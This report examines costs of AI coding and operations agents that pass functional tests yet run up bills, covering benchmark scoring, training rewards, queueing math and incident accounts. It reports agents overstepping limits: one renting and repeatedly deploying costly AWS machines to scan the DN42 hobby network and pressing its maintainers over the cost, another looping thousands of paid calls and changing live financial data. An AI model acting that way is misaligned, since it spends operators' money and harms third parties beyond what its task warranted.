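# Costs that only appear at scale and why functional tests of AI agents miss them

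## What functional tests check and how costs grow beyond them

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a cloud account. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in its sample. To decide whether an agent has succeeded at a programming task, developers mostly run functional tests, which check that software, or an agent, produces the right result, regardless of cost.

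An agent can therefore pass every test and still leave a cost behind, such as a cloud bill, a slow program, or traffic that another organisation pays for. The cost is often too small to notice during the test, but it grows with repetition, time and load (the amount of data, users or requests a system handles at once). Programmers knew about this problem long before agents existed. It has become more pressing because agents now write most of the new code at some companies, and because developers use functional tests to compare and train agents.

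### From passing tests to a score and a reward

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a prominent coding benchmark, from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294.

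The model under test receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase, and produces a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The scoring program applies the patch and runs the tests. Some tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that older functions still work. If the patch applies and every test passes, the issue counts as resolved, and the score is the percentage of issues resolved. The score does not depend on how long the patched code runs or how much memory it needs. *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the speed of code, lists SWE-bench among the benchmarks that do not evaluate running time. It adds that unit tests, the small tests of single functions, are poorly suited to measuring running time because projects need them to finish quickly and so keep heavier performance measurements elsewhere.

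The best agents now score close to the maximum. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human experts checked, the top result on September 1, 2026 was 97%, according to Vals AI's public leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The leaderboard no longer adds new models because results have saturated. Two agents that both score 97% may still write code whose running costs differ by any factor.

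A small experiment by the evaluation group METR found that an agent's code can pass its tests without being fit for use. In METR's *Research Update*, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, attempted 18 issues from two open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and judged that none was ready to merge as it stood, including four that had passed all the tests. The model is old and the sample is small, so the 38% has little bearing on current agents, but the reviewers' checklist is more relevant here. It covered wrong core functionality, thin tests, missing documentation, formatting faults and other problems of code quality. It had no separate item for speed or operating cost, even though METR designed the review to be stricter than the tests.

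The same pass or fail result can also serve as a reward, the number that training pushes an agent to increase. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks of the same type as SWE-bench's. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and its patch earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The paper's training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task eight times and compares each attempt's reward with the other seven. If all eight are equal, the model learns nothing from that task.

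If all eight patches pass but one runs a thousand times slower than the rest, all eight get a reward of 1, and training does not favor the fast patches over the slow one. If four pass and four fail, training equally reinforces the four that passed, even if one of them is slow.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the tests accept wrong patches. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26.1% were wrong by a conservative rule, which counted a patch as wrong only if the researchers had a script that gave the same output on the original code and the human fix but a different output on the patch. This rule would not count a patch that produces the right output but is far too expensive to run, so such patches would add to the 26.1%. The study did not set out to measure how many there were.

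Developers have signals besides functional tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and finds that test results are the most faithful reward for fixing issues wherever tests exist, but that efficiency, security and readability are hard to combine with correctness in one number. Training with explicit budgets addresses this difficulty directly. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) reports the pass rate separately from five other qualities, including efficiency, which it measures by comparing the generated program's running time with that of a reference program. Anthropic notes in its engineering advice on evaluating agents that a team can track response time, token use and cost per task on a fixed set of tasks. These measurements are useful, but they capture cost only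 at the size of the test.

### Run cost, product cost and externality

Who pays for a cost, and when the spending stops, depends on where the cost arises. The examples here are invented.

Run cost is what an agent spends while doing a task, and it stops growing when the agent stops. It includes tool calls, the machines the agent occupies, and the tokens it reads and writes, which are the units of text providers use to bill for a model. For example, a developer might ask an agent to rename one function, and the agent might reread the whole project before every edit, spending $40 on tokens when $1 would have been enough. The new name is correct everywhere, so the tests pass despite the extra spending.

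Product cost is the cost of running the code or infrastructure that an agent leaves behind. Suppose an agent sets up a nightly sales report that needs a database server for 20 minutes at $3 an hour, but its script never switches the server off. The company pays $72 a day instead of $1. The report is right every morning, and the spending continues until someone notices that the server is still running.

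An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose action caused it. For example, an agent might build a price-comparison page that downloads a small shop's entire catalogue every minute, when once a day would be enough. The shop then sends 1,440 copies a day and pays for the traffic. The page shows the right prices, and the expense appears only in the shop's records, not in the agent's log or on its owner's cloud bill.

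A low figure for one of these costs is weak evidence that the others are low. An agent can spend ten cents on tokens and write code that costs thousands of dollars a month to operate. Another agent may spend an extra dollar measuring its program, find the slow part, and save many times that amount. A team that judges agents only by run cost would rate the second agent lower.

### Growth with data

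A program that finds duplicate customer records by comparing every record with every other makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n records. A test with 100 records takes 4,950 comparisons, which finish in about half a millisecond at 10 million comparisons a second. A real job with a million records has 10,000 times as much data but needs about 100 million times as many comparisons, or about 5 × 10¹¹, which take about 14 hours at the same speed.

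If the duplicates are exact copies, a better program sorts the records first, so copies end up next to each other. Sorting n records takes roughly n log₂ n comparisons, which is about 660 for 100 records and 20 million for a million records. With this program, the real job takes two seconds. On the 100 test records, the two programs differ by less than half a millisecond and both return the right answer, so both pass a functional test.

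A test with 10,000 records would have shown the difference, because the program that compares every pair takes five seconds at that size and the sorting program takes about 13 milliseconds. A developer can also time a program at two data sizes. If doubling the number of records quadruples the time, the work grows with the square of the number of records. This pattern is clear only when the measured times are well above the random variation between runs, and distinguishing a small slowdown from that variation requires statistics.

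### Multiplication by volume

In other cases, the cost per unit stays the same, but the total becomes large because there are so many units. Suppose an agent changes a website so that every page load calls a paid translation service, at $0.002 a call. A test that loads 50 pages costs ten cents. With two million page views a day, the site's owner pays $4,000 a day, or about $1.5 million a year. If most visitors read the same few hundred pages, the code could have stored each translation and reused it at almost no cost.

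The cost of running an agent also multiplies with the number of tasks. Vals AI lists a cost per task next to each score. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% at $1.29 a task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 reached 96.4% at $0.10, a difference of three tasks out of 500. Running the whole benchmark costs about $645 with the first model and $50 with the second, a difference that hardly matters to a laboratory. A company that gave its agents 100,000 tasks of similar size each month would pay about $129,000 a month with the first model and $10,000 with the second.

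This is the easiest kind of growth to predict, since it only requires multiplying the price by the expected count. But someone has to know both numbers, and a functional test records neither.

### Contention

Contention arises when requests have to wait for one another. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers a simplest case. One server handles requests in order of arrival. They arrive at random times, on average λ per second, and the time to serve each one also varies at random, such that the server could finish μ per second on average. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time that a request spends in the system, waiting included, is

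1/(μ − λ) seconds.

If λ reaches μ, the queue grows without limit. With μ = 100, serving one request takes 10 milliseconds on average. The table gives the mean time a request spends in the system before and after a patch that makes each request take 5% longer to serve.

| Requests per second (λ) | Mean time at 10 ms per request | Mean time at 10.5 ms per request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 ms | 12 ms |
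| 50 | 20 ms | 22 ms |
| 90 | 100 ms | 191 ms |
| 95 | 200 ms | 4.2 s |
| 99 | 1 s | grows without limit |

A functional test usually sends one request at a time. That request would take about 10 milliseconds before the patch and 10.5 after, a difference few people would investigate. At 95 requests a second, the same patch raises the mean response time from a fifth of a second to more than four seconds. Unlike this model, many real services run on several servers and add machines automatically when load rises. Users may then notice little, but the slower code leads to a larger cloud bill.

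The model also gives the delay that each request causes for others. The mean number of requests in the system is λ/(μ − λ). Its derivative with respect to λ, μ/(μ − λ)², is the total delay that one more request adds. For μ = 100 and λ = 95 requests per second, that is 4 seconds. The new request itself spends 0.2 seconds in the system, and the other 3.8 seconds fall on other people's requests, so a sender who watches only their own response time sees a twentieth of the delay they cause. When the sender and the other users belong to different organisations, the delay to others is an externality. At λ = 10, that delay is about one millisecond.

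### What a test environment removes

According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a benchmark usually ends when a hidden set of tests passes, whereas a company's work continues through security review, deployment, monitoring and maintenance. The costs in the examples above arise mostly in those later stages. Test environments differ by design from the conditions in those stages. In *Larger Testing*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, Graves compares a unit test to a physics problem set in a vacuum, because engineers remove real dependencies, networks and data so that tests run fast and give the same answer every time. Five omissions matter for finding costs.

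Functional tests lack large datasets because engineers mostly write test data by hand. Graves observes that such data covers a narrow range of cases and tends to reflect its author's assumptions. A hundred records are enough to check whether a program finds duplicates.

Functional tests also leave out other users. Some of Google's services receive thousands or millions of queries a second, and Graves explains that such volumes are hard to reproduce in a unit test. To learn how a system behaves under load, engineers run a separate load test. *The Missing README* gives the example of 10, 100 or 1,000 people using the system at once. A stress test keeps raising the load until the system fails.

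Costs can also grow with running time. A program that writes one gigabyte of temporary files a day and never deletes them will leave about 350 kilobytes after a 30-second test and 365 gigabytes after a year. The test environment usually disappears after the test, along with the files.

The fourth omission is the failure of a dependency, meaning any outside service that a program relies on. In tests, engineers often replace the service with a stand-in that returns a prepared answer and does not time out unless someone programs it to. If a program has three layers and each tries a failed call three times before giving up, one user request produces one call to the stand-in, but 27 calls to the real service when it is already failing. Graves adds that the engineer who writes the test usually defines how the stand-in behaves, and may be wrong about how the real service does. An agent that writes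 both the code and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

Finally, functional tests omit the bill. The stand-in for the translation service is free, and a test that uses the real service adds ten cents to an account that the person reading the test results may never check. Vals AI runs each SWE-bench task in an isolated container, a sealed-off copy of a small computer system, and publishes the cost of running the agent on each task. It has no figure for what the patched code would cost to operate because nobody puts that code into use.

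Teams could put all of this back, but larger tests are slower, they fail more often for reasons unrelated to the code, and Graves notes that it is often unclear who should maintain them. Another option is what Google's *Testing for Reliability* calls production tests. Engineers run these on a live service, with real data, users and bills, whereas they run traditional tests offline during development. But the code must be in service before a production test can run, so the test can't stop a costly change from being released.

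In practice, few tests address these matters. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, report that in open-source projects that build agents, only about 7–8% of tests check anything other than function, and most of those check security. Performance, memory use and behaviour under failure are tested even less. They attribute this partly to the lack of realistic workloads during unit testing and partly to agent frameworks that seldom let developers inject faults. Their figure covers tests of the agents themselves, not how well agents test the code they write.

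### Human programmers and the pace of agents

Tests written by human programmers have all of these gaps too. Graves was describing the work of Google's own engineers, and mentions a global outage at the company in 2013 after an untested change to network settings. Human teams have always covered part of the gap in other ways. A reviewer recognises a loop over every pair of records, a colleague remembers that the customer table has a million rows, or someone watches a new service during its first week. These habits require human attention for each change, and agents increase the number of changes much faster than the amount of attention available.

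He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer had asked for a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, in April 2026, AI had written about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

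The share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is much weaker evidence about cost, because developers revert a change after noticing a fault, and a growing bill may go unnoticed for months. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. An AI reviewer may well spot a loop over every pair of records, perhaps more reliably than a tired human, but the study did not test that.

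Supervision of agents is also changing. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The median stretch of independent work lasts around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Experienced users still monitored the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. In a large sample of interruptions, 17% occurred because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

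So people at the keyboard do notice some run cost, because they have to wait. Product costs and externalities mostly build up after the session ends, and the loss is then the rate of spending multiplied by the time until someone checks. An agent that starts 50 servers at $3 an hour each at 6 p.m. and leaves them running has spent $2,100 by 8 a.m. the next day, even if it finished its task at 6:05 p.m.

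## The agent that ran up a $6,531 cloud bill to scan a hobby network

In May 2026, an agent rented large cloud machines to scan DN42, a network where hobbyists practise with the technology of the internet's backbone. The scan never took place, but after about a day the person running the agent reported a bill of $6,531.30. According to DN42's own site, volunteers run the network with no central authority. One participant's page, *dn42*, describes it as mostly low-cost virtual servers joined by tunnels over the ordinary internet.

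### From the first request to the bill

Nearly everything known about the incident comes from *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), a blog post by the network engineer Lan Tian. On May 9, an account named JertLinc3522 posted a request on the site where DN42 registers its members' networks. The account said it was an AI agent whose user wanted it to join DN42 and "create an index of the network". The user had given it a key to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account and set the key's expiry the following week as the deadline. The agent's instructions forbade it to write code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to register the network for it. The maintainers closed the request, pointed the agent to the registration guide and told it to ask its owner for permission.

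The operator agreed, and the agent filed a pull request later that day. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post about the case, the agent proposed to scan a vast block of private internet addresses, fd00::/8, every hour at 100 gigabits per second (Gbps). It chose five m8g.12xlarge machines for this, each of which AWS lists with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5 Gbps network connection. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* adds that the agent also set up load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. A Korean summary of the post, *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* (2026), notes that the agent started the machines before finishing the scanning code.

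The agent created all this with CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds every item listed in a template. The operator later said the agent had deployed the same template many times, which duplicated the machines, load balancers and functions. Meanwhile, the agent kept reminding the maintainers that its machines were "consuming credits with each passing hour".

After about 24 hours, the operator shut the agent down and wrote, "i have stopped the agent, the cost too high". About an hour later, an email to DN42's mailing list gave the bill as $6,531.30 and asked for donations in a cryptocurrency. The members refused. The operator later reported that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894.

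Outsiders can check little of this. Logan Kelly of Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, found that the original request requires a sign-in and that the email is missing from the public archive. The five machines appear in the agent's own pull request, as Lan Tian quotes it. The bill, the reduction and the repeated deployment are known only from the operator's account. Lan Tian also gives the bill as $6,531.10 in one place, and warns that the chat logs in the post may be edited for formatting and grouping.

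On the first day, one DN42 member thought the request did not read like an agent's and suspected a scam. The Context's *Three agent mishaps, one root cause* (2026) reports that some readers suspect an impersonator wrote the operator's later messages, and that Lan Tian conceded on June 12 that "bankrupted" was an exaggeration.

### What the bill could have paid for

The five machines account for only a small part of the reported bill. Holori's *AWS m8g.48xlarge Price* lists a machine four times as large at $8.617 an hour in one of AWS's US regions. If price is proportional to size, as it usually is within a family of AWS machines, each m8g.12xlarge costs about $2.15 an hour. Five of them would cost about $259 for 24 hours, or about 4% of the $6,531 bill. Vantage's *m8gd.12xlarge* lists a version with built-in disks at $2.768 an hour, and five of those would still cost only $332 for 24 hours.

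Something must therefore have multiplied the cost, possibly repeated deployment. If machines made up the whole bill, about 126 of them must have run for a full day, or some 25 copies of the original five. The load balancers, functions, network traffic or a more expensive region could account for part of the difference. One DN42 member mentioned "30 aws servers" when refusing the donation, but 30 of these machines would have cost only about $1,550 for the day. AWS also caps the resources each account can use, and 126 machines would have needed a quota of about 6,000 virtual processors. Without an itemised bill or the account's quotas, the operator's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

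DN42's members also tried to increase the agent's costs. Lan Tian describes a "silent consensus" in the chat channel to waste its tokens and AWS resources. Members asked it to calculate how long its scan would take and gave it an absurd procedure for letting people opt out. They also sent it to a tarpit, a website that generates endless nonsense for AI programs to read, but the agent recognised the text as random words. A section of Lan Tian's post is titled "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic". Egress is data leaving AWS's network, which AWS charges for by the gigabyte.

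The wasted tokens probably added nothing to the $6,531 AWS bill, since model providers normally bill for tokens separately. They would appear on the AWS bill only if the agent used a model through AWS, and the agent's token costs are unknown. Distracting the agent may have kept the machines running longer, at $10.77 an hour for one set or about $269 an hour for 25 sets.

Traffic could have added more. At an assumed price of nine cents a gigabyte, a member downloading at 1 Gbps, a fast connection by DN42's standards, would take 450 gigabytes an hour and add about $40 to the bill. It would take about 155 hours of such downloading to explain the whole gap between $259 and $6,531, or about 22 hours each for seven members. A coordinated group could have added hundreds of dollars this way, but no traffic figures are public. The operator blamed the repeated deployments.

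### A scan that no machine could finish

InfoQ reports community estimates that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. At list price, the five machines would cost about $7,860 a month, more than 1,500 times as much. The $5 estimate only makes sense for a much smaller scan than the agent proposed, because no server could have completed the proposed scan.

The agent planned to scan the whole fd00::/8 block every hour. The block contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, or about 10³⁶. With 64-byte probes, a 100 Gbps connection can send about 195 million probes a second. At that rate, scanning a single standard subnet of 2⁶⁴ addresses would take about 3,000 years. A DN42 member's rough estimate in the chat was also on the order of a thousand years. The full block contains 2⁵⁶ such subnets.

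Nearly all of those addresses are unused, so a practical scan would first find out which ranges DN42's members have announced. Records of the network's routing would supply that list, but members disagreed about whether the records were available outside DN42. Scanning is fairly common there. People usually announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate, according to Lan Tian, and a small server can handle that.

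The agent's plan would also have imposed an externality on the network's members. Many of them have connections of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second, so the scan's total traffic would have been 100 to 1,000 times what one of them could receive. The agent still described its data gathering as "unobtrusive". Because the scan never ran, the members lost only time, and they spent some of that teasing the agent for fun. The AWS bill was a run cost, since the machines served the agent's own task.

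### The delay between cloud use and billing data

According to Lan Tian's account, the operator noticed the spending when several charges appeared on their credit card. A spending alert might not have come much sooner. AWS updates its budgeting tool up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass a threshold before it sends a notification. AWS's advice on budgets says the billing data behind the tool refreshes at least once a day. An answer to *How long does AWS Cost Explorer take to update all data* on AWS re:Post, the company's question site, says its cost reports also refresh at least every 24 hours, with some data arriving later.

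AWS logs activity much faster than it calculates costs. Its CloudTrail service records requests such as "start this machine" or "deploy this template". *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes, which AWS does not guarantee. A team can therefore set an alert on requests that create machines or other resources, instead of waiting for the charges.

The table shows how much an operator would have spent on machines alone by the time an alert arrived, assuming the machines all started at once.

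| Delay before the alert | One set of five machines | 25 sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $0.90 | $22 |
| 12 hours | $129 | $3,230 |
| 24 hours | $259 | $6,460 |

A provisioning alert still needs a person or program to respond to it. It also needs a rule for what counts as unusual, because the log records the type of machine but not whether the task justifies its price. A team might set the alert to trigger whenever an agent starts a machine with more than eight processors or deploys the same template twice in an hour.

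Such rules catch only the events a team thought to list. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and received a $14,000 charge in one day. Attackers had stolen its keys and used them to run AI models through Bedrock, an AWS service that rents out models. The attackers needed no new machines, so an alert on new machines would have missed them, but an alert on model calls could have caught them within minutes. Spending alerts arrive later but cover every kind of charge, so a team has reason to use both kinds of alert.

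Kelly points out that the public record does not show whether the operator in the DN42 case had set a spending alert, so the case is not evidence that one failed. The argument against relying on spending alerts alone is based on AWS's published update times.

### What a test would have recorded

The agent never produced its index, so it would have failed a functional test of the whole task. An agent that read the registration guide, found that it lacked permission and stopped without spending anything would also have failed, so a pass rate would not distinguish between the two.

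Tests of the individual steps could have made the agent look better. The table lists checks that a developer might write and the cost that each one misses.

| Step | Functional check | Cost left out |
|---|---|---|
| Start the machines | Five machines run and respond | $10.77 an hour |
| Deploy the template again | The deployment finishes without errors | Another $10.77 an hour per copy |
| Wait for DN42's approval | The machines stay available | $259 a day per copy, with no scan |

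In a ten-minute test, one set of machines would cost $1.80, or nothing with a stand-in for AWS.

Suppose instead that the task came with AWS's price list and a $5 budget, and that approval took a simulated day. One set of machines would use up the budget in 28 minutes. The test could calculate the cost by multiplying each machine's hourly price by the simulated hours, without renting real machines. It would then distinguish an agent that waits for approval before starting machines from one that starts them immediately.

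A price alone might not have exposed the repeated deployments, because the agent may have had no reason to deploy again in a test where everything worked the first time. The developer would also have to delay a response or make a deployment appear to fail, then count the machines still running at the end. Agents can repeat paid model calls in the same way, without creating any machines.

### The operator's permissions and the agent's judgment

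The Context blames the operator for giving the agent a powerful key with no spending limit and no human review. On this view, the agent's permissions determine whether a mistake costs a few dollars or thousands. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant whom InfoQ quotes, likewise recommends blocking expensive types of machine before giving an agent any freedom.

The prices support much of this argument. If the key had allowed only the smallest machine in the same family, which has one processor, five machines would have cost about $5.40 for the day, and 25 copies of that five-machine setup would have cost $135. A quota on total processors would also have stopped most of the copies, and a hard spending limit could have covered other charges.

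But The Context goes too far when it argues that the incident was certain to happen even if the agent had judged every step correctly. An agent with good judgment would have worked out that the scan was impossible, or at least waited for permission to connect before renting anything. It would also have switched off the idle machines, whereas this agent mentioned their cost as a reason for the maintainers to hurry.

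The operator blamed the agent and concluded, according to Lan Tian's chat logs, that "next time a better agent is needed". The conclusion suited the operator, who was asking strangers to pay the bill, but it is not entirely wrong. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, suggested that someone who had to start the machines by hand might have asked what they would cost. Delegating the work also removed that chance to consider the cost.

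*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* attributes the agent's choice to training, which it says favours the most expensive defensible reading of a goal. It offers no evidence for this and does not identify the model. A reward that ignores cost would not correct wasteful behaviour, but one incident is not enough to show that training caused it.

Permissions limit how much money an agent can lose, and its judgment affects how often it comes near that limit. An operator can restrict a key's permissions in an afternoon but usually can't retrain the model, so permissions are the more practical place to start. However, they don't stop an agent from wasting money within its limits, and a company with thousands of agents could still pay for many such small mistakes.

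The operator promised to restart with a smaller agent, a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. The restricted key could have reduced the next bill, depending on its permissions. The scanning limit would have protected DN42's connections but done little to reduce the cost of the machines, because AWS charges the same hourly price whether they are busy or idle.

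## Amazon's $1.8 million matching job and agents caught in loops

The DN42 agent ran up its bill by renting machines, but a program can also spend a great deal on tokens alone. Amazon spent $1.8 million running a model on a project it never put into use. At a financial company, an agent spent about $50,000 in less than an hour because of one damaged record.

### Three overruns at Amazon

The Financial Times broke the Amazon story on July 30, 2026, and the other published accounts rely on its report. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI*, several people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a staff meeting earlier that week. A French article, *Amazon dépense par erreur 1,8 M$ en utilisant une IA Claude*, dates the meeting to July 28. At the meeting, senior engineers told colleagues that moving tasks from conventional programs to AI models had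 caused "unplanned" spending.

The largest case was an Amazon project that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings in the company's online shop. TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026) reports that the project cost $1.8 million, exceeded its budget by 860%, and ran for five months before anyone noticed the overrun. *Internal cost overruns on AI projects* adds that Amazon never rolled it out. An overrun of 860% implies an original budget of about $187,500. If spending was even over the five months, the project used up that budget in a little over two weeks and then continued to cost $12,000 a day.

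Amazon also spent about $541,000 more than expected on building financial auditing tools. A project to speed up deliveries in its logistics network cost an extra $134,000, which took more than two weeks to catch, according to TechSpot. The matching job's overspend was 12 times the logistics project's, mostly because the job ran for longer. Averaged over time, the matching job overspent by about $10,750 a day and the logistics project by at most $9,600.

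Amazon never put the matching project into operation, so the $1.8 million was spent on building it, not on running a finished product. The press accounts of the other two projects don't separate the cost of building the software from that of running it. The matching project may not have involved an agent, since a simple program that sends a model one record at a time would also fit the description.

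The technical cause is not public. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* gives two examples of how such bills can arise: a program that keeps resending the same request, and a job run on a whole catalogue instead of a sample. It does not attribute either example to the Financial Times. The Next Web also blames monthly invoices for the late discovery, but five months would normally bring about five invoices. AWS's billing data lags by only a day or so, which explains even less of the delay.

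An Amazon spokesperson told PYMNTS that the company was "experimenting, learning and improving" its use of AI, and accused critics of "cherry-picking small, isolated examples". The combined cost of the three cases is small for Amazon, at about 0.004% of one month's revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* gives the company's latest quarterly revenue as more than $181 billion.

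It is harder to judge whether these overruns are isolated. The engineers reportedly told staff that the overspending was not a one-time event, but they had picked these cases as warnings, and nobody has published how many projects stayed within budget. Any list of known cases would also leave out overruns that nobody has noticed yet.

### Why the same mistake used to be cheap

At the meeting, the engineers called these errors "catastrophically expensive" and said that similar mistakes in conventional systems had been "trivially cheap". Suppose a bug makes a company's program check 10 million product listings ten times instead of once. A conventional program that handles 10,000 listings a second would finish in just under three hours, which would cost about $3 on a machine that rents for $1 an hour. If a model did the checking and read 1,000 tokens for each listing, at $3 per million tokens,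 the ten passes would cost $300,000.

The Next Web argues that Amazon's own cloud sells tools that would have caught the overrun. AWS's Bedrock service charges half price for batched requests, and Anthropic's smaller model, Haiku, costs a third as much as Sonnet. If both savings had applied to the whole $1.8 million, the project would have cost $300,000, still 60% over its budget. It is also unclear whether Haiku could have done the matching, and neither saving would have helped anyone notice the overrun.

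### The accounting agent and the corrupted record

Amazon's matching job lost money over months, while the accounting agent ran up its $50,000 bill before most billing systems would have shown the first charge. The accounting agent's case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a special report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Most of the report deals with attackers who use or manipulate AI, but no attacker was involved in this case. Pogorelec (2026) headlined an article on the report *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

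*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that runs its own agents, describes an incident at an unnamed global financial-services provider. The provider had an agent that looked for anomalies in its accounting ledger and resolved them. The agent could read and change the provider's billing databases directly. When it found a corrupted null value (a database's marker for a missing entry), it called a formatting tool to deal with the record, but the tool failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record itself. It made more than 15,000 paid calls to other services in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

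That is about $3.30 a call, four calls a second and more than $800 a minute. A model usually needs several seconds to answer, so the agent probably had many calls running at once, or many of the calls went to faster services. Churchill does not break the bill down. At $3 per million input tokens, $3.30 would pay for 1.1 million tokens, far more than one ledger record should require.

The disrupted transactions may have cost more than the calls, but no figure for them is public. If customers could not pay or receive money, they bore part of the cost. The agent could disrupt transactions because it had permission to change live data. Churchill points out that the task only required it to read the ledger and, at most, propose corrections. With that narrower access, it could still have wasted money on calls but could not have disrupted the transactions.

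Churchill also argues that adversarial testing could not have caught the problem because there was no adversary. That is true of security tests that imitate an attacker, but a developer could have found the problem by giving the agent a ledger with one damaged record, making the formatting tool return an error every time, and counting the calls. If the test stopped the agent after 50 calls, it would cost about $170 at the price above, or almost nothing with stand-ins for the paid services. An agent would pass if it reported the record to a person and moved on.

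The same test works for any tool the agent depends on, provided the agent's framework lets developers inject faults, so the developer doesn't need to foresee this particular null value. An ordinary functional test would have used valid records and checked that the ledger balanced at the end.

### How the cost of a loop grows

Even when an agent makes one call at a time, the cost of a loop grows faster than the number of calls. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at every turn the program that runs the agent resends the instructions, the task, everything the agent has done and every result it has received.

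Let c be the number of tokens in the instructions and task, and k the number of tokens that each turn adds to the history. The model reads c tokens on the first turn, c + k on the second and c + (i − 1)k on turn i. Over n turns, the total is

nc + kn(n − 1)/2 tokens.

The second term has the same form as the number of comparisons a program makes when it checks every pair of customer records for duplicates. It hardly matters in a short run but accounts for nearly the whole bill in a long one. With c = 10,000 and k = 2,000, an agent reads 190,000 tokens over ten turns and 41.8 million over 200, which is 220 times as many tokens for 20 times as many turns. At $3 per million tokens, the shorter run costs $0.57 and the longer one about $125.

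Prompt caching lowers these figures. The provider stores its processed version of text that the model has already read, and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. On Bedrock, according to The Next Web, cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price. In the best case, the provider charges the full price for each token once and a tenth of it each time the model rereads that token. Over 200 turns, 408,000 tokens are billed at the full price and about 41.4 million at a tenth. The table compares the costs with and without caching, excluding any charge for storing the text.

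| Turns | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $0.57 | $0.13 |
| 50 | 2.95 million | $8.85 | $1.18 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $32.70 | $3.83 |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $125.40 | $13.64 |
| 400 | 163.6 million | $490.80 | $51.26 |

Caching makes the 200-turn run about nine times cheaper, but that run still costs about 100 times as much as the ten-turn run. Because the cost grows with the square of the length, a 90% discount on rereading lets a loop run only about three times as long for the same money. If the agent's program shortens or edits an early part of the history, the provider charges full price for everything after that point. Providers also delete cached text after a period without use, so an agent that waits a long time for a tool may lose the discount.

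The formula leaves out the tokens the model writes. Providers charge more for these, but the model writes each one only once, so their cost grows in proportion to the number of turns.

The growth also stops once the history fills the model's context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can read at once. The program then has to drop or summarise older turns. The 400-turn run in the table needs a window of more than 800,000 tokens. A 200,000-token window would fill at turn 96, and each later turn would cost at most $0.60, so even 15,000 turns would cost no more than about $9,000. Resent history at these prices therefore can't explain the accounting agent's whole bill. The rest would have to come from a larger window, a more expensive model, the model's output or other paid services.

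Twenty separate runs of ten turns cost $11.40 without caching, about an eleventh of the price of one run of 200 turns. A developer can therefore save a lot of money by dividing a large task into independent parts and starting each with an empty history, as long as the agent doesn't have to spend many turns rediscovering what it already knew. Stopping a stuck agent at turn 50 instead of turn 200 saves 93% of the cost, which is one reason to train agents to give up early.

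### A $30,000 bill that may not involve a loop

Long runs can also be expensive when no agent is stuck. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026), an article on the technology site The Register, describes a reader who tried Claude Opus, a larger Anthropic model, through Bedrock. The reader's charges for April 2026 came to $30,141.33. The reader had been using AWS Cost Anomaly Detection, which looks for unusual spending and sends alerts, but it did not prevent the bill.

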